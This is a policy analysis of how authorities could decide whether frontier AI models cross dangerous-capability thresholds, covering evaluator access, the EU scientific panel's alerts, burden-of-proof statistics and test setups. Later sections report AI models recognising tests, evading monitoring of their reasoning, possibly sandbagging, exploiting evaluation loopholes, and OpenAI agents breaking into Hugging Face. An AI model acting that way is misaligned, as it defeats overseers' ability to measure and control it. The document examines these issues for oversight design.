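The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* describes how developers would submit models to the body up to 30 days before release, to be tested for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and would become a condition of releasing a model in the United States once the process had proved effective. The body's findings could then keep a model off the American market, which no Illinois audit can do.

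The case for this approach is partly practical. An industry-funded body could pay technical experts more than the civil service does, and could build tests to reuse for every company. If all developers had to pay a levy to one body, none could switch to a more lenient auditor, which would reproduce an important part of the Gujarat reform.

The industry as a whole would still be paying for its own supervision. The Council's article, by former AI officials from the NSA and NIST and a digital policy specialist, compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when issuers of securities paid the agencies that rated them. FINRA requires its public governors to outnumber those from the industry, but the article warns that public governors can develop conflicts of interest too. The problem could be worse in AI. FINRA oversees thousands of firms, so no single brokerage is likely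 to dominate it, whereas a body with five main contributors would find it hard to risk angering any of them.

The article proposes separating the writing of safety standards from the testing. Funding for the standards would come only from outside the industry, while AI companies could help fund shared testing equipment. This would stop a developer from paying for a favourable definition of "dangerous", though the testers applying it would also need protection from the companies.

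A body with early access to every leading model would also face security problems that FINRA has no experience with. It would be an obvious target for foreign spies, and some of its findings would be national security secrets. Publishing them could help attackers, but concealing them would leave the public unable to judge the body's work. According to the article, allied governments would probably not accept an American body funded by American companies as the source of international standards.

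### Evaluators who need the developer's permission

All of these plans assume that an outside auditor can see enough to reach a sound conclusion. Brundage and colleagues found in late 2025 that most outside evaluators had the same access to models as ordinary users. A few got more, usually under confidential contracts negotiated separately with each developer. Developers could substantially influence when an assessment happened, what it covered and what became public, and some did not name the evaluators they had used.

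An evaluator that relies on a developer for access to its models has a conflict of interest even if it takes no money from the developer, because it may not get the next model if it publishes an embarrassing result. Accreditation does not address this conflict unless it comes with a legal right of access.

Evaluators also depend on the developer's employees, who know which tests gave odd results and which documents to ask for. Evaluators can't always count on keeping these contacts, as a dispute at OpenAI showed in October 2026. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that the company had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for what it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found the three broke its policies on handling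 sensitive information.

The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

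The public accounts do not establish what the researchers shared or whether they had permission. Developers have good reason to control sensitive information, because a careless disclosure could help someone steal a model or attack their systems. But other employees may now hesitate to answer an evaluator's questions, even if OpenAI's account is correct.

Whistleblower laws only partly help evaluators get information from a developer's staff. Illinois will require large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting process and to give monthly updates to employees who use it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. This helps employees who want to report wrongdoing, but evaluators mostly need routine conversations with people who have nothing to report. Illinois gives its auditors a right to "materials", which may not include conversations. A law could give accredited auditors the right to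 interview staff in private, and specify what employees may tell them and how to keep that information secure.

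## Determination and alerts by independent scientific panels

A publicly appointed panel of experts can judge a model without being paid by its developer. The EU has such a panel, which can warn the AI Office that a model may have crossed a capability threshold but cannot make that determination itself. After a warning, the Commission decides what to do. No AI law in force in the EU or the United States leaves the determination to a panel.

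Article 68 of the AI Act created the EU panel. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), its tasks include advising on which models belong in the systemic-risk class, helping to develop tests, supporting national authorities and issuing qualified alerts. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) contains the detailed rules.

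### How a qualified alert works

The European Commission's *Article 90* lets the panel issue an alert if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the Article 51 conditions for the systemic-risk class. The Article 51 ground suits a model that nobody has notified, such as the invented hacking model that stayed below the compute threshold. The risk ground also covers models already in the class, so the panel could issue an alert about Astra even though nobody doubts its legal classification. "Reason to suspect" is a low standard, and the panel does not have to test a model before issuing an alert.

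Members can start preparing an alert on their own initiative, but issuing one takes a simple majority of the whole panel, or 31 of its 60 members. The alert must give the developer's point of contact, describe the facts and explain the panel's reasons. It can include information the panel gathered itself, for instance at a hearing with outside experts, which any three members can ask the chair to arrange.

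The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to request information from the developer, evaluate the model or require corrective measures. It must inform the European AI Board before doing any of these. If it decides to do none of them, it must close the alert. The two weeks start only when the alert is complete, and the Office can delay the start by asking for more information. The deadline applies only to the decision, so an evaluation could still take months.

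An alert may also give the Commission a firmer legal basis for testing the invented model. Article 92 leaves doubt about whether the Commission can test models outside the class. But after an alert, Article 90 lets it use its investigative powers "for the purpose of assessing the matter", and the matter can be whether an unlisted model belongs in the class.

### Access to evidence

The panel can ask the Commission to request documents from a developer, but cannot demand them itself. It must ask through a rapporteur, the member appointed to lead a particular task, and at least a third of the panel (20 members) must agree. The rapporteur must show that the task is impossible without the documents and that the request goes no further than necessary. The AI Office then has two weeks to accept the request or refuse it with reasons.

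If the developer supplies the documents, only the rapporteur and the contributors to that task, normally two, may read them. An alert requires 31 votes, but as few as three people may have seen the confidential evidence. The other voters must rely on what those three can tell them.

Members who start an alert themselves are in a weaker position. They work unpaid, because the Commission pays only for tasks that the AI Office has requested. The Office, which helps run the panel's secretariat, also has a say in whether they get a rapporteur, and without one they can't request documents. Their alerts are therefore likely to depend on public evidence. That could be enough for a model as widely tested as Astra, but probably not for one whose developer has kept its best hacking results private.

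### Warning without deciding

The panel can warn early because the Commission makes the decision. An alert imposes no duties on the developer, so a mistaken one does little more than take up some of the AI Office's time, and the panel can risk a few false alarms. If the panel's vote placed a model in the systemic-risk class, its 60 part-time experts would have to hear the developer's case, gather evidence and defend their decision in court. The Commission has lawyers for that work and is politically accountable for the result.

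The Commission can quietly ignore the panel. The regulation requires the AI Office to give reasons when it refuses a request for documents, but not when it closes an alert. It also doesn't clearly require anyone to publish alerts. The secretariat must publish the panel's "opinions or recommendations", with exceptions for secrets, but the regulation doesn't specify whether an alert counts as either. A Commission worried about European competitiveness could close an inconvenient alert without the public learning of it. A duty to publish alerts and the reasons for closing them, with trade secrets removed, would fix much of this without giving the panel any power to decide.

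The panel also depends on the AI Office, the body it is supposed to alert, for staff, money and documents. The Office runs the panel's secretariat jointly with the Commission's research service, and the secretariat must agree to the panel's rules of procedure. The Commission appoints the chair after the panel recommends one. Article 68, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, does protect the experts' conclusions by forbidding them to take instructions from anyone.

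### The panel's first six months

Bertuzzi (2025) reported for MLex in July 2025 that the Commission would rely on the panel's alerts from August 2025 until it gained its full investigative powers a year later. But applications to join the panel closed only in September 2025, and the Commission announced the 60 appointments on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), so there was no panel to issue alerts for the first ten of those twelve months.

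Members serve renewable two-year terms. They nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge academic, as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair, according to the European Commission. At a special meeting with Commissioner Virkkunen on 9 October, the panel discussed models escaping their developers' control, the difficulty of monitoring them, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems.

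The panel then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the summer's incidents. It met in person for the first time on 23 November. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel spent the morning on enforcement updates and the afternoon scoping its initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control.

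There is no public report of a qualified alert. The Commission's accounts of the panel's work and Uuk's newsletter of 24 November don't mention one. The panel may have issued an alert that wasn't published, but it probably hasn't, because it was still scoping its initial work in late November. An alert about the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents would have added little, because the AI Office was already asking questions. So far the panel has given technical advice on an investigation that began without it, and has not had to warn the Office about a model the Office had missed.

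### Evaluators on the panel

Most members work in universities, but several come from organisations that test models for developers. Marius Hobbhahn, who co-wrote the proposal for measuring high-impact capabilities, co-founded Apollo Research. Hjalmar Wijk has designed evaluations at METR, and Adam Gleave co-founded FAR.AI, another testing organisation. Miles Brundage, who was lead author on *Frontier AI Auditing*, worked at OpenAI until 2024.

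During their terms, experts may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The rule refers to experts' own contracts and does not clearly cover their employer's contracts, so a researcher whose organisation tests OpenAI's models for a fee could qualify for the panel.

Such ties should appear in a public declaration of interests. The form in the European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) covers the previous five years of employment, consultancy, advisory posts and public advocacy, as well as research funding for the expert or the expert's institution. It also covers patents, current investments above €10,000 in any one company, and the interests of partners, parents and children. Experts must update the declaration when their circumstances change.

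A declared interest is not automatically a conflict. The Commission reviews the declarations and can reject a candidate, keep a member out of certain meetings or drafting work, or require the member to abstain from a vote.

The regulation requires a majority of the panel's full membership for an alert, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against it. If ten of the 60 members had to abstain because of ties to a developer, an alert would still need 31 votes, or 62% of the remaining 50 members. The abstentions would therefore favour the developer. When members have to abstain, the threshold ought to be a majority of those entitled to take part.

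The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) wanted a much stricter approach. In a 2024 letter to the Commission, *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, it argued that conflicts of interest must be eliminated because they cannot be managed. It warned that AI companies had spent heavily on think tanks and universities to influence regulators indirectly. It also predicted that developers would successfully challenge decisions if the panel was not objectively impartial, citing a case that D&A Pharma won against the Commission and the EU's medicines agency in March 2024. In medicine approvals, too, experts only advise, so leaving the final decision to the Commission would not necessarily protect that decision from such a challenge.

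Zenner (2025), in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, argued that the panel "necessarily requires independent third-party evaluators" because they have direct experience uncovering what models can do. Zenner, who advises the MEP Axel Voss, accepted that the best researchers often have research grants or testing contracts from industry, but considered such ties tolerable if enough other members have none and the panel is impartial as a group.

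METR's work on OpenAI's o3 model shows why this experience is useful. According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), METR warned that its tests were "not robust to sandbagging" and that it had lacked information needed to interpret the results. Someone who has run such a test is less likely to accept a low score as proof that a model is safe. ICCL's complaint about universities also weakens its own remedy, because an academic whose department takes company money also has a conflict of interest. Zenner has the better argument about who should sit on the panel, but that does not mean evaluators should vote on their own clients' models. They could explain the technical evidence and leave the vote to others.

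Developers may object to other members for the opposite reason. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS, 2026) employs panel member Mantas Mazeika and campaigns on the dangers of AI. Moës has led The Future Society, one of the groups behind the open letter calling for full enforcement of the AI Act. Candidates are asked on the declaration form about positions they have defended in public, but excluding everyone with a known view on AI risk would leave few experts to choose from.

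The composition rules concentrate on nationality. Each EU or European Economic Area country should have between one and three members, provided it has a suitable candidate, and nationals of these countries must fill at least 48 seats. They currently hold 49. Zenner doubted that every small country could supply a specialist in the most advanced models and wanted the Commission to use the exceptions the rules allow. The rules set no similar limit on how many members can come from one institution. The University of Cambridge notes that three members, including the chair, belong to one of its research centres and that two others used to.

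### The record of American drug committees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has used expert panels for much longer. Before deciding whether to approve a drug, it can convene an advisory committee, which usually discusses the evidence in public and votes. The FDA does not have to follow the vote. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) examined 409 meetings from 2010 to 2021 and compared 298 votes with what the FDA had done by November 2022.

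| What the committee voted on | Votes | Votes the FDA followed |
|---|---|---|
| New drugs, committee in favour | 147 | 142 (97%) |
| New drugs, committee against | 60 | 40 (67%) |
| New uses for approved drugs | 57 | 51 (89%) |
| Safety measures for drugs on the market | 26 | 23 (88%) |
| Withdrawal of accelerated approvals | 8 | 6 (75%) |
| Total | 298 | 262 (88%) |

The FDA eventually approved a third of the new drugs that its advisers had voted against. One year after the vote, it had followed 85% of positive recommendations and 88% of negative ones. The median wait for approval was 700 days after a negative vote, compared with 74 after a positive one. The later approvals did not always overrule the advisers, since new evidence may have appeared during the wait, but the FDA usually didn't ask the committee to look at that evidence before approving the drug.

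Safety votes are the closest parallel to a qualified alert, since they concern products already in use. The FDA departed from only three of 26 such votes, each time declining to take a safety measure the committee had recommended. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (2019) similarly found that when the two disagreed between 2008 and 2015, the FDA was less likely than its advisers to make safety changes. It was also less likely to approve new products, so the agency was not simply more lenient than its committees.

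High agreement between the FDA and its advisory committees does not prove that the committees have much influence. Daval and colleagues point out that committees may persuade the FDA, predict what it was going to do anyway, or meet under conditions that favour the answer it wants. The agency can also choose not to consult a committee. It held 50 committee meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. Over roughly the same period, the share of new drugs that a committee reviewed before approval fell from over half to 6%.

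Both trends have since worsened. BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*, citing the investment bank Jefferies, reports that the FDA departed from three of seven votes (43%) in 2025, compared with 16% from 2020 to 2024. Seven votes are too few to establish a change in attitude, because even if the chance of a departure were still 16% for each vote, three or more would occur in about 9% of such years. The decline in meetings is firmer evidence, because Jefferies analysts attributed the lack of new ones to a September 2025 decision to phase out committees for individual drugs. A senior official had called them redundant and a lot of work for companies and the agency.

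The EU panel's clear advantage over these committees is that it can issue an alert without being asked. The AI Office could stop giving it paid work but could not legally prevent 31 members from sending a warning. The American committees have the advantage of publicity. The FDA damaged its reputation when it approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after a nearly unanimous public vote against it. The AI Office would run less risk of such damage if it closed an alert that nobody outside had seen.

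### The United Nations panel

The United Nations has an AI panel with a broader subject and less power. The General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members. The panel publishes annual reports on the opportunities and risks of non-military AI, and shorter briefs on new issues. The reports are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", which means the panel assesses evidence without telling governments what to do. The UN does not review or approve the findings.

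The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI announced its first brief in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The brief examined how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, said that three conditions for losing control had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The panel concluded that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could reliably control more capable agents. It did not predict a severe loss of control.

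The panel can examine what a particular model did, but its conclusion has no legal effect on that model. The panel has no procedure like Article 90's for requiring an authority to respond within two weeks, and its mandate does not let it classify a model or order a developer to change one. The panel is therefore less useful for applying a capability threshold, but developers also have less reason to fight over its membership or challenge its findings in court.

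The UN panel's work could still contribute to a determination elsewhere. Bengio is also a member of the EU panel, which could cite the UN brief in an alert because the brief is public. But the UN panel found that the governance problem is shifting from models to agents, whose risk depends partly on the tools and environment around them. A qualified alert must concern a general-purpose model, so the EU panel would have to explain how much of the danger came from the model itself.

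## Burden of proof and presumptions when capability is uncertain

Whoever decides, tests sometimes won't show whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. The legal duty must still either apply or not, so the law needs a rule for which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive.

Lawyers distinguish between two burdens and the standard of proof. The party with the burden of producing evidence must give the decider some evidence, and loses if it offers none. The party with the burden of persuasion loses if the decider isn't convinced after seeing all the evidence. The standard of proof is how convinced the decider has to be. American civil courts usually require a claim to be more likely true than not, while criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt.

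A law can place the burden of producing evidence on one party and the burden of persuasion on another. For example, it could require a developer to hand over all its test results but require the authority to prove from them that the model has crossed the threshold. The case for making the developer produce the evidence is strong, because hardly anyone else has it. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of a test, or whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. Once the authority has the results, the developer's advantage is much smaller. Who should bear the burden of persuasion then depends mostly on whether it would be worse to wrongly find that a model has crossed the threshold or to miss one that has.

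### How the AI Act's presumption works

A rebuttable presumption treats one fact as proved once another is shown, unless the affected party disproves the presumed fact. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, as reproduced by the AI Act Service Desk, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, so the Commission doesn't have to test it. The compute figure is easy to establish because the developer must report it to two significant figures and explain how it made the estimate.

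Below the threshold, the Commission has no presumption to rely on and must use the Annex XIII criteria to show that a model belongs in the stricter class. Two models trained with 9.9 × 10^24 and 1.1 × 10^25 operations may be equally capable, but without other evidence only the second goes into that class.

Under Article 52(2) of the EU AI Act, the arguments that a developer attaches to its notification must be "sufficiently substantiated". Read literally, the article lets the developer contest the risk its model poses but not the model's capability. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also let the developer succeed by showing that its model's capabilities don't match those of the most advanced models, because the Act defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities.

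A developer that takes this route must supply what it knows about the model's abilities, including actual or forecast benchmark results. Forecasts matter because the notification may be due before training begins. The developer can make them with a scaling analysis, which extrapolates from smaller models' scores. The Commission also strongly advises developers to describe the model's architecture and size, its training data and methods, and the tools it is likely to use.

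The standard of proof is less clear. Article 52 requires the developer to "demonstrate" that there is no systemic risk, which suggests full proof. Under the guidelines, the Commission will check whether the developer's arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. These tests differ slightly, because a developer might raise obvious doubt about the presumption without disproving it. Neither is easy to pass, and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, failed a similar test under the EU's Digital Markets Act. The guidelines don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

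Suppose a company trains a model with 1.3 × 10^25 operations, using dated methods and poor data. The model scores 40% on a science benchmark where the leading models score 90%, and it fails every attempt to take over a simulated network that they take over every time. This company has a good case, because its model is far behind and only just above the threshold. A company whose model used 4 × 10^26 operations and scored 85% would have a poor case, because the Commission takes into account how far a model exceeds the threshold, and this model used 40 times the threshold amount.

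The Commission judges a model against the most advanced ones at the time of notification, so as the best models improve, more providers of models just above 10^25 operations will have a convincing rebuttal, until the Commission raises the threshold.

A developer can't rebut the presumption by pointing to its safeguards. In the Commission's view, a model with good filters still poses systemic risks, and the filters are part of how the developer manages those risks. This leaves little to argue for a developer that admits its model is among the most capable, because a general-purpose model that matches the leaders can usually do at least some of the same harmful things.

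According to the European Commission, submitting arguments doesn't suspend the developer's duties, so if the arguments fail, the duties date from when the model met the capability condition. If the arguments succeed, the duties end when the Commission informs the developer. The developer must notify again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if it learns that the information it gave was seriously incomplete or misleading. The Commission can then reverse its decision. It can also designate the model under Annex XIII, but it would have to make the case for that itself.

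### Thirty failures in thirty attempts

The burden of proof can decide a case even when a test has gone as well as possible for the developer. Suppose a law attaches a duty to any model that succeeds at a dangerous task in at least 5% of attempts. A tester runs a model 30 times, and it fails every time. A model with a true success rate of exactly 5% would fail all 30 attempts with a probability of 0.95^30, or about 21%, so a model that has reached the threshold could plausibly produce this result.

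When a model fails all 30 attempts at a task, statisticians usually report a 95% upper bound on its true success rate. This is the rate at which 30 straight failures would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^30 = 0.05 gives about 9.5%, so at this level of confidence the true rate could be zero, 5% or 9%.

If the developer has to prove that the model is below the 5% trigger, it loses, because the upper bound is 9.5%. If the authority has to prove that the model has reached the trigger, it also loses, because the model had no successes. Even four successes in 30 attempts wouldn't be enough, since a model exactly at the trigger would succeed at least that often about 6% of the time. It would succeed at least five times only about 1.6% of the time, so the authority would need five successes to prove its case at the same level of confidence. With zero to four successes, neither side can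 prove its case, and whichever side bears the burden of persuasion loses.

More testing can help the developer. After 59 straight failures, the upper bound falls just below 5%. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the AI Security Institute's hardest network cost $168, so 59 such runs would cost about $10,000, which any frontier developer could afford. But lower triggers need many more attempts. A developer would need 299 straight failures to get the bound below 1%, and 2,995 to get it below 0.1%. A study of whether a model can guide novices through laboratory work would also be much harder to repeat.

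The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. If the model failed because the testers forgot to give it a web browser, it would fail the 59th attempt for the same reason as the first, so the extra runs would prove very little.

### Deciding how much doubt is tolerable

Requiring 95% confidence is a statistical convention, and there is no particular reason to apply it to a legal duty. Decision theory can set the acceptable level of doubt based on the consequences of being wrong. Let p be the probability that the model has crossed the trigger, C the cost of imposing a needless duty, and L the loss from failing to impose a needed one.

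Imposing the duty wastes C if the model hasn't crossed, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C. Not imposing it loses L if the model has crossed, for an expected cost of p × L. The duty is worth imposing when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to:

p > C / (C + L)

If a missed duty is 20 times as bad as a needless one, C is 1, L is 20 and the cutoff is 1/21, or about 4.8%. At a probability of 10%, the expected harm is 0.9 from imposing the duty and 2 from not imposing it, so the duty should apply even though the model probably hasn't crossed the threshold.

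| Cost of a needless duty (C) | Loss from a missed duty (L) | Apply the duty when the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 5 | 16.7% |
| 5 | 20 | 20% |
| 1 | 20 | 4.8% |
| 1 | 100 | 1.0% |

The civil courts' standard of "more likely than not" matches the top row, where the two mistakes are equally bad. Few people would accept that assumption for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon.

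Both costs are open to dispute. A developer knows what a duty would cost it but has a reason to exaggerate that amount. C should also include losses to other people, such as security staff who would have used a delayed model to find and fix flaws in their own systems.

L is even more uncertain, because it concerns disasters that are rare or have never happened. Someone who thinks a model could help start a pandemic will choose an enormous figure, while someone who thinks a novice would fail in the laboratory anyway will choose a small one. L also covers only the harm that the duty would have prevented, so it may be modest even for a very dangerous model if the duty is merely to publish a summary of test results. A developer could also argue that delaying its model prevents little harm if a competitor already sells a similar one. No test can settle these questions, so lawmakers or a regulator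 should choose the ratio before a particular company's product is at stake.

The rule also needs a value for p, which the 95% bound doesn't supply. The probability that a model has crossed the threshold depends partly on what the decider believed before the test. If the decider considered every success rate from 0% to 100% equally likely, then after 30 straight failures there is about a 20% probability (0.95^31) that the true rate is 5% or more. That is well above the 4.8% cutoff, so the duty applies. The developer would need 59 straight failures to get below the cutoff, which matches the earlier number only because of the figures chosen.

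Suppose instead that the decider thought there was an even chance that the model couldn't do the task at all, and otherwise treated every success rate as equally likely. The same 30 failures would leave a probability of only 0.6%, and the duty would not apply. A regulator and a developer could easily start from different assumptions and reach opposite answers from the same results, without either making a mistake. The AI Act's presumption partly avoids this dispute by fixing, before the Commission sees any tests, what it must assume about a model above the threshold.

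### The effect of the test setup

These calculations treat the success rate as a property of the model, but it also depends on the software that connects the model to the test. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model must figure out without instructions. It doesn't measure a dangerous ability, but it shows unusually clearly how much the setup can matter.

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. The gap was larger for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 97.5% with an adapted setup and 49.8% with the standard one.

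The two setups differ mainly in memory. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it has saved, while the adapted setup preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup, at a cost of about $26,000, and 99.9% with the adapted one, for about $19,000. The lower score therefore didn't come from a smaller budget. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-6 Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapted setup with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points above its best result in the standard setup, where it ran at maximum effort.

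OpenAI had found the problem in July while investigating low scores by GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

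If a law set a trigger at 80% on a test like this, GPT-6.2 Astra would have crossed it in one setup and fallen short in the other, and both scores would be accurate. A rule that assigns the burden of proof is incomplete unless it also specifies the test setup. ARC Prize uses a generic setup partly to compare models fairly. OpenAI argues that tests should use the settings developers use in their real products.

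OpenAI's approach is better for deciding whether a model is dangerous, because an attacker will use the best tools available. A low score from a model with no memory of its own reasoning mostly shows how it performs with that handicap. The choice is harder under the EU's definition, which compares a model with the most advanced ones. According to Faisal, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard setup at 81.2%. GPT-6.2 Astra is 11 points behind it there but has a perfect score in its own setup. A developer contesting its model's classification would naturally submit the lower score. The Commission could prevent this by comparing models using the setup that suits each one best.

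On ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI had good commercial reasons to look for a higher score. A developer trying to stay below a legal threshold has the opposite incentive, and an outsider may not know which settings to change. This is another reason to require developers to submit their best results and the settings they used to get them.

### Models that recognise a test

A poor test setup can hide a capability by accident. A model may also hide one by behaving differently when it recognises a test, and this second problem seems to be growing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning.

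GPT-6.2 Astra's scores on OpenAI's High-level biology tests fell slightly. Mowshowitz worries that the model may have recognised the tests and deliberately underperformed, but says this worry comes more from a general concern about sandbagging than from the scores. A small fall could easily have another cause, and a model can recognise a test and still do its best. Models have so far evaded monitoring mostly when testers told them to, as OpenAI reported of GPT-6 Astra. There is stronger evidence that a model could underperform without the testers noticing, and this is enough to weaken any argument based on its failing a test.

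Suppose a decider thinks there is a 5% chance that a model can do the dangerous task but would deliberately fail every test of it. The developer could report 59 failed attempts or 5,900, and the decider's probability that the model had crossed the trigger would still be at least 5%. With C at 1 and L at 20, the duty would apply however many failures the developer reported.

The developer would need a different kind of evidence. It could give the model extra training on the task, which should make deliberate failure harder to sustain, or examine the model's internal activity during the test. Both methods require close access to the model, so an authority would again depend on the developer for the results.

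A genuine success is still good evidence, because a model can't fake an attack that works. But Bengio and colleagues report that models have also become more likely to exploit loopholes in evaluations. A model that finds the answer file instead of solving the task may appear to have a capability that it lacks. The developer should be able to challenge an adverse finding on that ground, and records of what the model did in each attempt would usually show whether the success was genuine.

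### "Cannot rule out" and "no data, no market"

Developers have their own rule for doubtful cases, which is to apply safeguards unless tests can rule the capability out. The companies that added safeguards in 2025 without concluding that their models needed them were in effect following this rule. OpenAI also followed it in August 2026, when it restricted work on Astra before establishing that the model was Critical. The rule places the burden of persuasion on whoever claims that a model lacks the capability.

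The phrase "cannot rule out" doesn't specify a level of doubt. Taken literally, it covers every model, since even 59 straight failures leave some chance that the true success rate is above 5%. Each company decides for itself when the remaining chance is too small to matter. After 30 failures, one company could say it had ruled the capability out and another could say it had not, and neither would have broken its own policy.

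The EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, has a firmer rule in Article 5, titled "No data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must generally register it with the European Chemicals Agency before selling it in the EU. The registration must include information about the substance's properties and hazards, with more required for larger quantities.

REACH's registration rule mainly requires companies to produce evidence. Registration doesn't certify that a substance is safe, and authorities that want to restrict one generally have to show that it poses an unacceptable risk. For substances of very high concern, such as some that cause cancer, REACH can require a company to obtain an authorisation for their use, and the company must make the case for it.

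| Rule | Who must supply the evidence | What happens if the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| "Cannot rule out" | The developer, for its own decision | The developer adds safeguards and can still release the model |
| AI Act, above 10^25 operations | The developer | The model stays in the stricter class but can remain on sale |
| AI Act, Commission designation below 10^25 operations | The Commission, which can request documents | The model stays out of the class |
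| REACH registration | The manufacturer or importer | The substance can go on sale if the required data are complete |

A similar rule for AI could link required tests to training compute, as REACH links required information to tonnage. Before releasing a model trained with more than a set amount of compute, a developer would have to submit the results of specified tests for dangerous capabilities, run with good elicitation. Missing results would block the release, but inconclusive results alone would not.

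This would distinguish a company that tested carefully and got an unclear answer from one that didn't test, whereas "cannot rule out" treats them alike. It would also remove the incentive for developers to avoid finding out what their models can do, which arises when an authority has to prove that a model has crossed a trigger and the developer has no duty to test.

The comparison with chemicals has limits. An AI model can gain abilities after testing when users connect it to new tools, whereas new research on a chemical may show that it is more toxic than anyone thought but doesn't make it more toxic. Test results for an AI model therefore go out of date much sooner.

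### The case against precaution

Any rule that makes a developer prove a model lacks a capability faces the objection that the proof may be impossible. Testers can report that particular methods failed to draw out the capability, but they can't show that nobody will ever find a better method. According to Recital 111 of the AI Act, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better after it has gone on the market. A developer that must prove this before release would therefore need evidence that may not exist until later.

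If no developer can meet the burden, every developer above the threshold has the duty, whatever its tests show. Lawmakers who want that outcome could openly impose the duty on all large models and save everyone the cost of testing. Precaution also means less scrutiny of each model, since an office as small as the EU's can't examine 30 doubtful models as closely as five.

The objection is persuasive against a demand for certainty, but a law can set a burden that developers can meet. It could specify the task, the number of attempts, the computing budget and the quality of elicitation, and let a negative result stand until the facts change. The Commission already does something similar, treating a successful rebuttal as settled unless the facts change substantially or the developer's information proves unreliable. Some dangerous models would pass such a test. Lawmakers would have to accept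 that risk openly, but could reduce it by requiring more attempts for the most harmful capabilities.

Cost is a separate objection, and it is strongest for small developers. If proper testing costs $300,000, a company with $500 million in revenue spends 0.06% of it on testing, while one with $5 million spends 6%. The smaller company is also less likely to employ people who can write a technical rebuttal. If arguing costs too much, it may accept a classification it could have overturned, which makes a legally rebuttable presumption effectively final.

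Compute thresholds protect many small companies from this, because training a model with 10^25 operations is too expensive for most of them. The protection is weaker for companies that modify other developers' models. According to the European Commission, a large enough modification of a model with high-impact capabilities can also create a duty to notify, and modifying such a model costs far less than training one from scratch. Companies with a small but unusually capable model, like the hypothetical hacking model, have the same problem if the Commission tries to designate the model.

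A public body could make evidence cheaper for small developers by running the standard tests free for companies below a certain revenue. It could also publish enough about the most advanced models' results for a small developer to compare its own model without buying access to its competitors' models. This would be better than lowering the standard of proof for small developers, because a model that can break into hospital networks is equally dangerous whoever made it.

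## The developer's right to notice, reasons and a hearing

Whoever bears the burden of proof, a fair procedure requires the authority to tell the developer what it proposes to find and show it the evidence, so that the developer can answer. The authority must also let the developer reply before it decides, and must give reasons for the outcome.

### What the EU owes a developer

Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives individuals and companies a right to good administration. Before an EU institution takes an individual measure that would harm a person or company, it must hear them. It must also let them see their file, except for confidential information and business secrets, and give reasons for its decision.

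Article 94 of the AI Act gives developers of general-purpose models the procedural rights that other companies have under the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation, which governs official checks on products. Before acting, the authority must normally give the company at least ten working days to respond. It must then state the exact grounds for its decision and tell the company how to challenge it, and by when. Before fining a developer, the Commission must also send it preliminary findings. Article 52 mentions no such step before a designation, so a developer facing one has to rely on Article 94 and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights.

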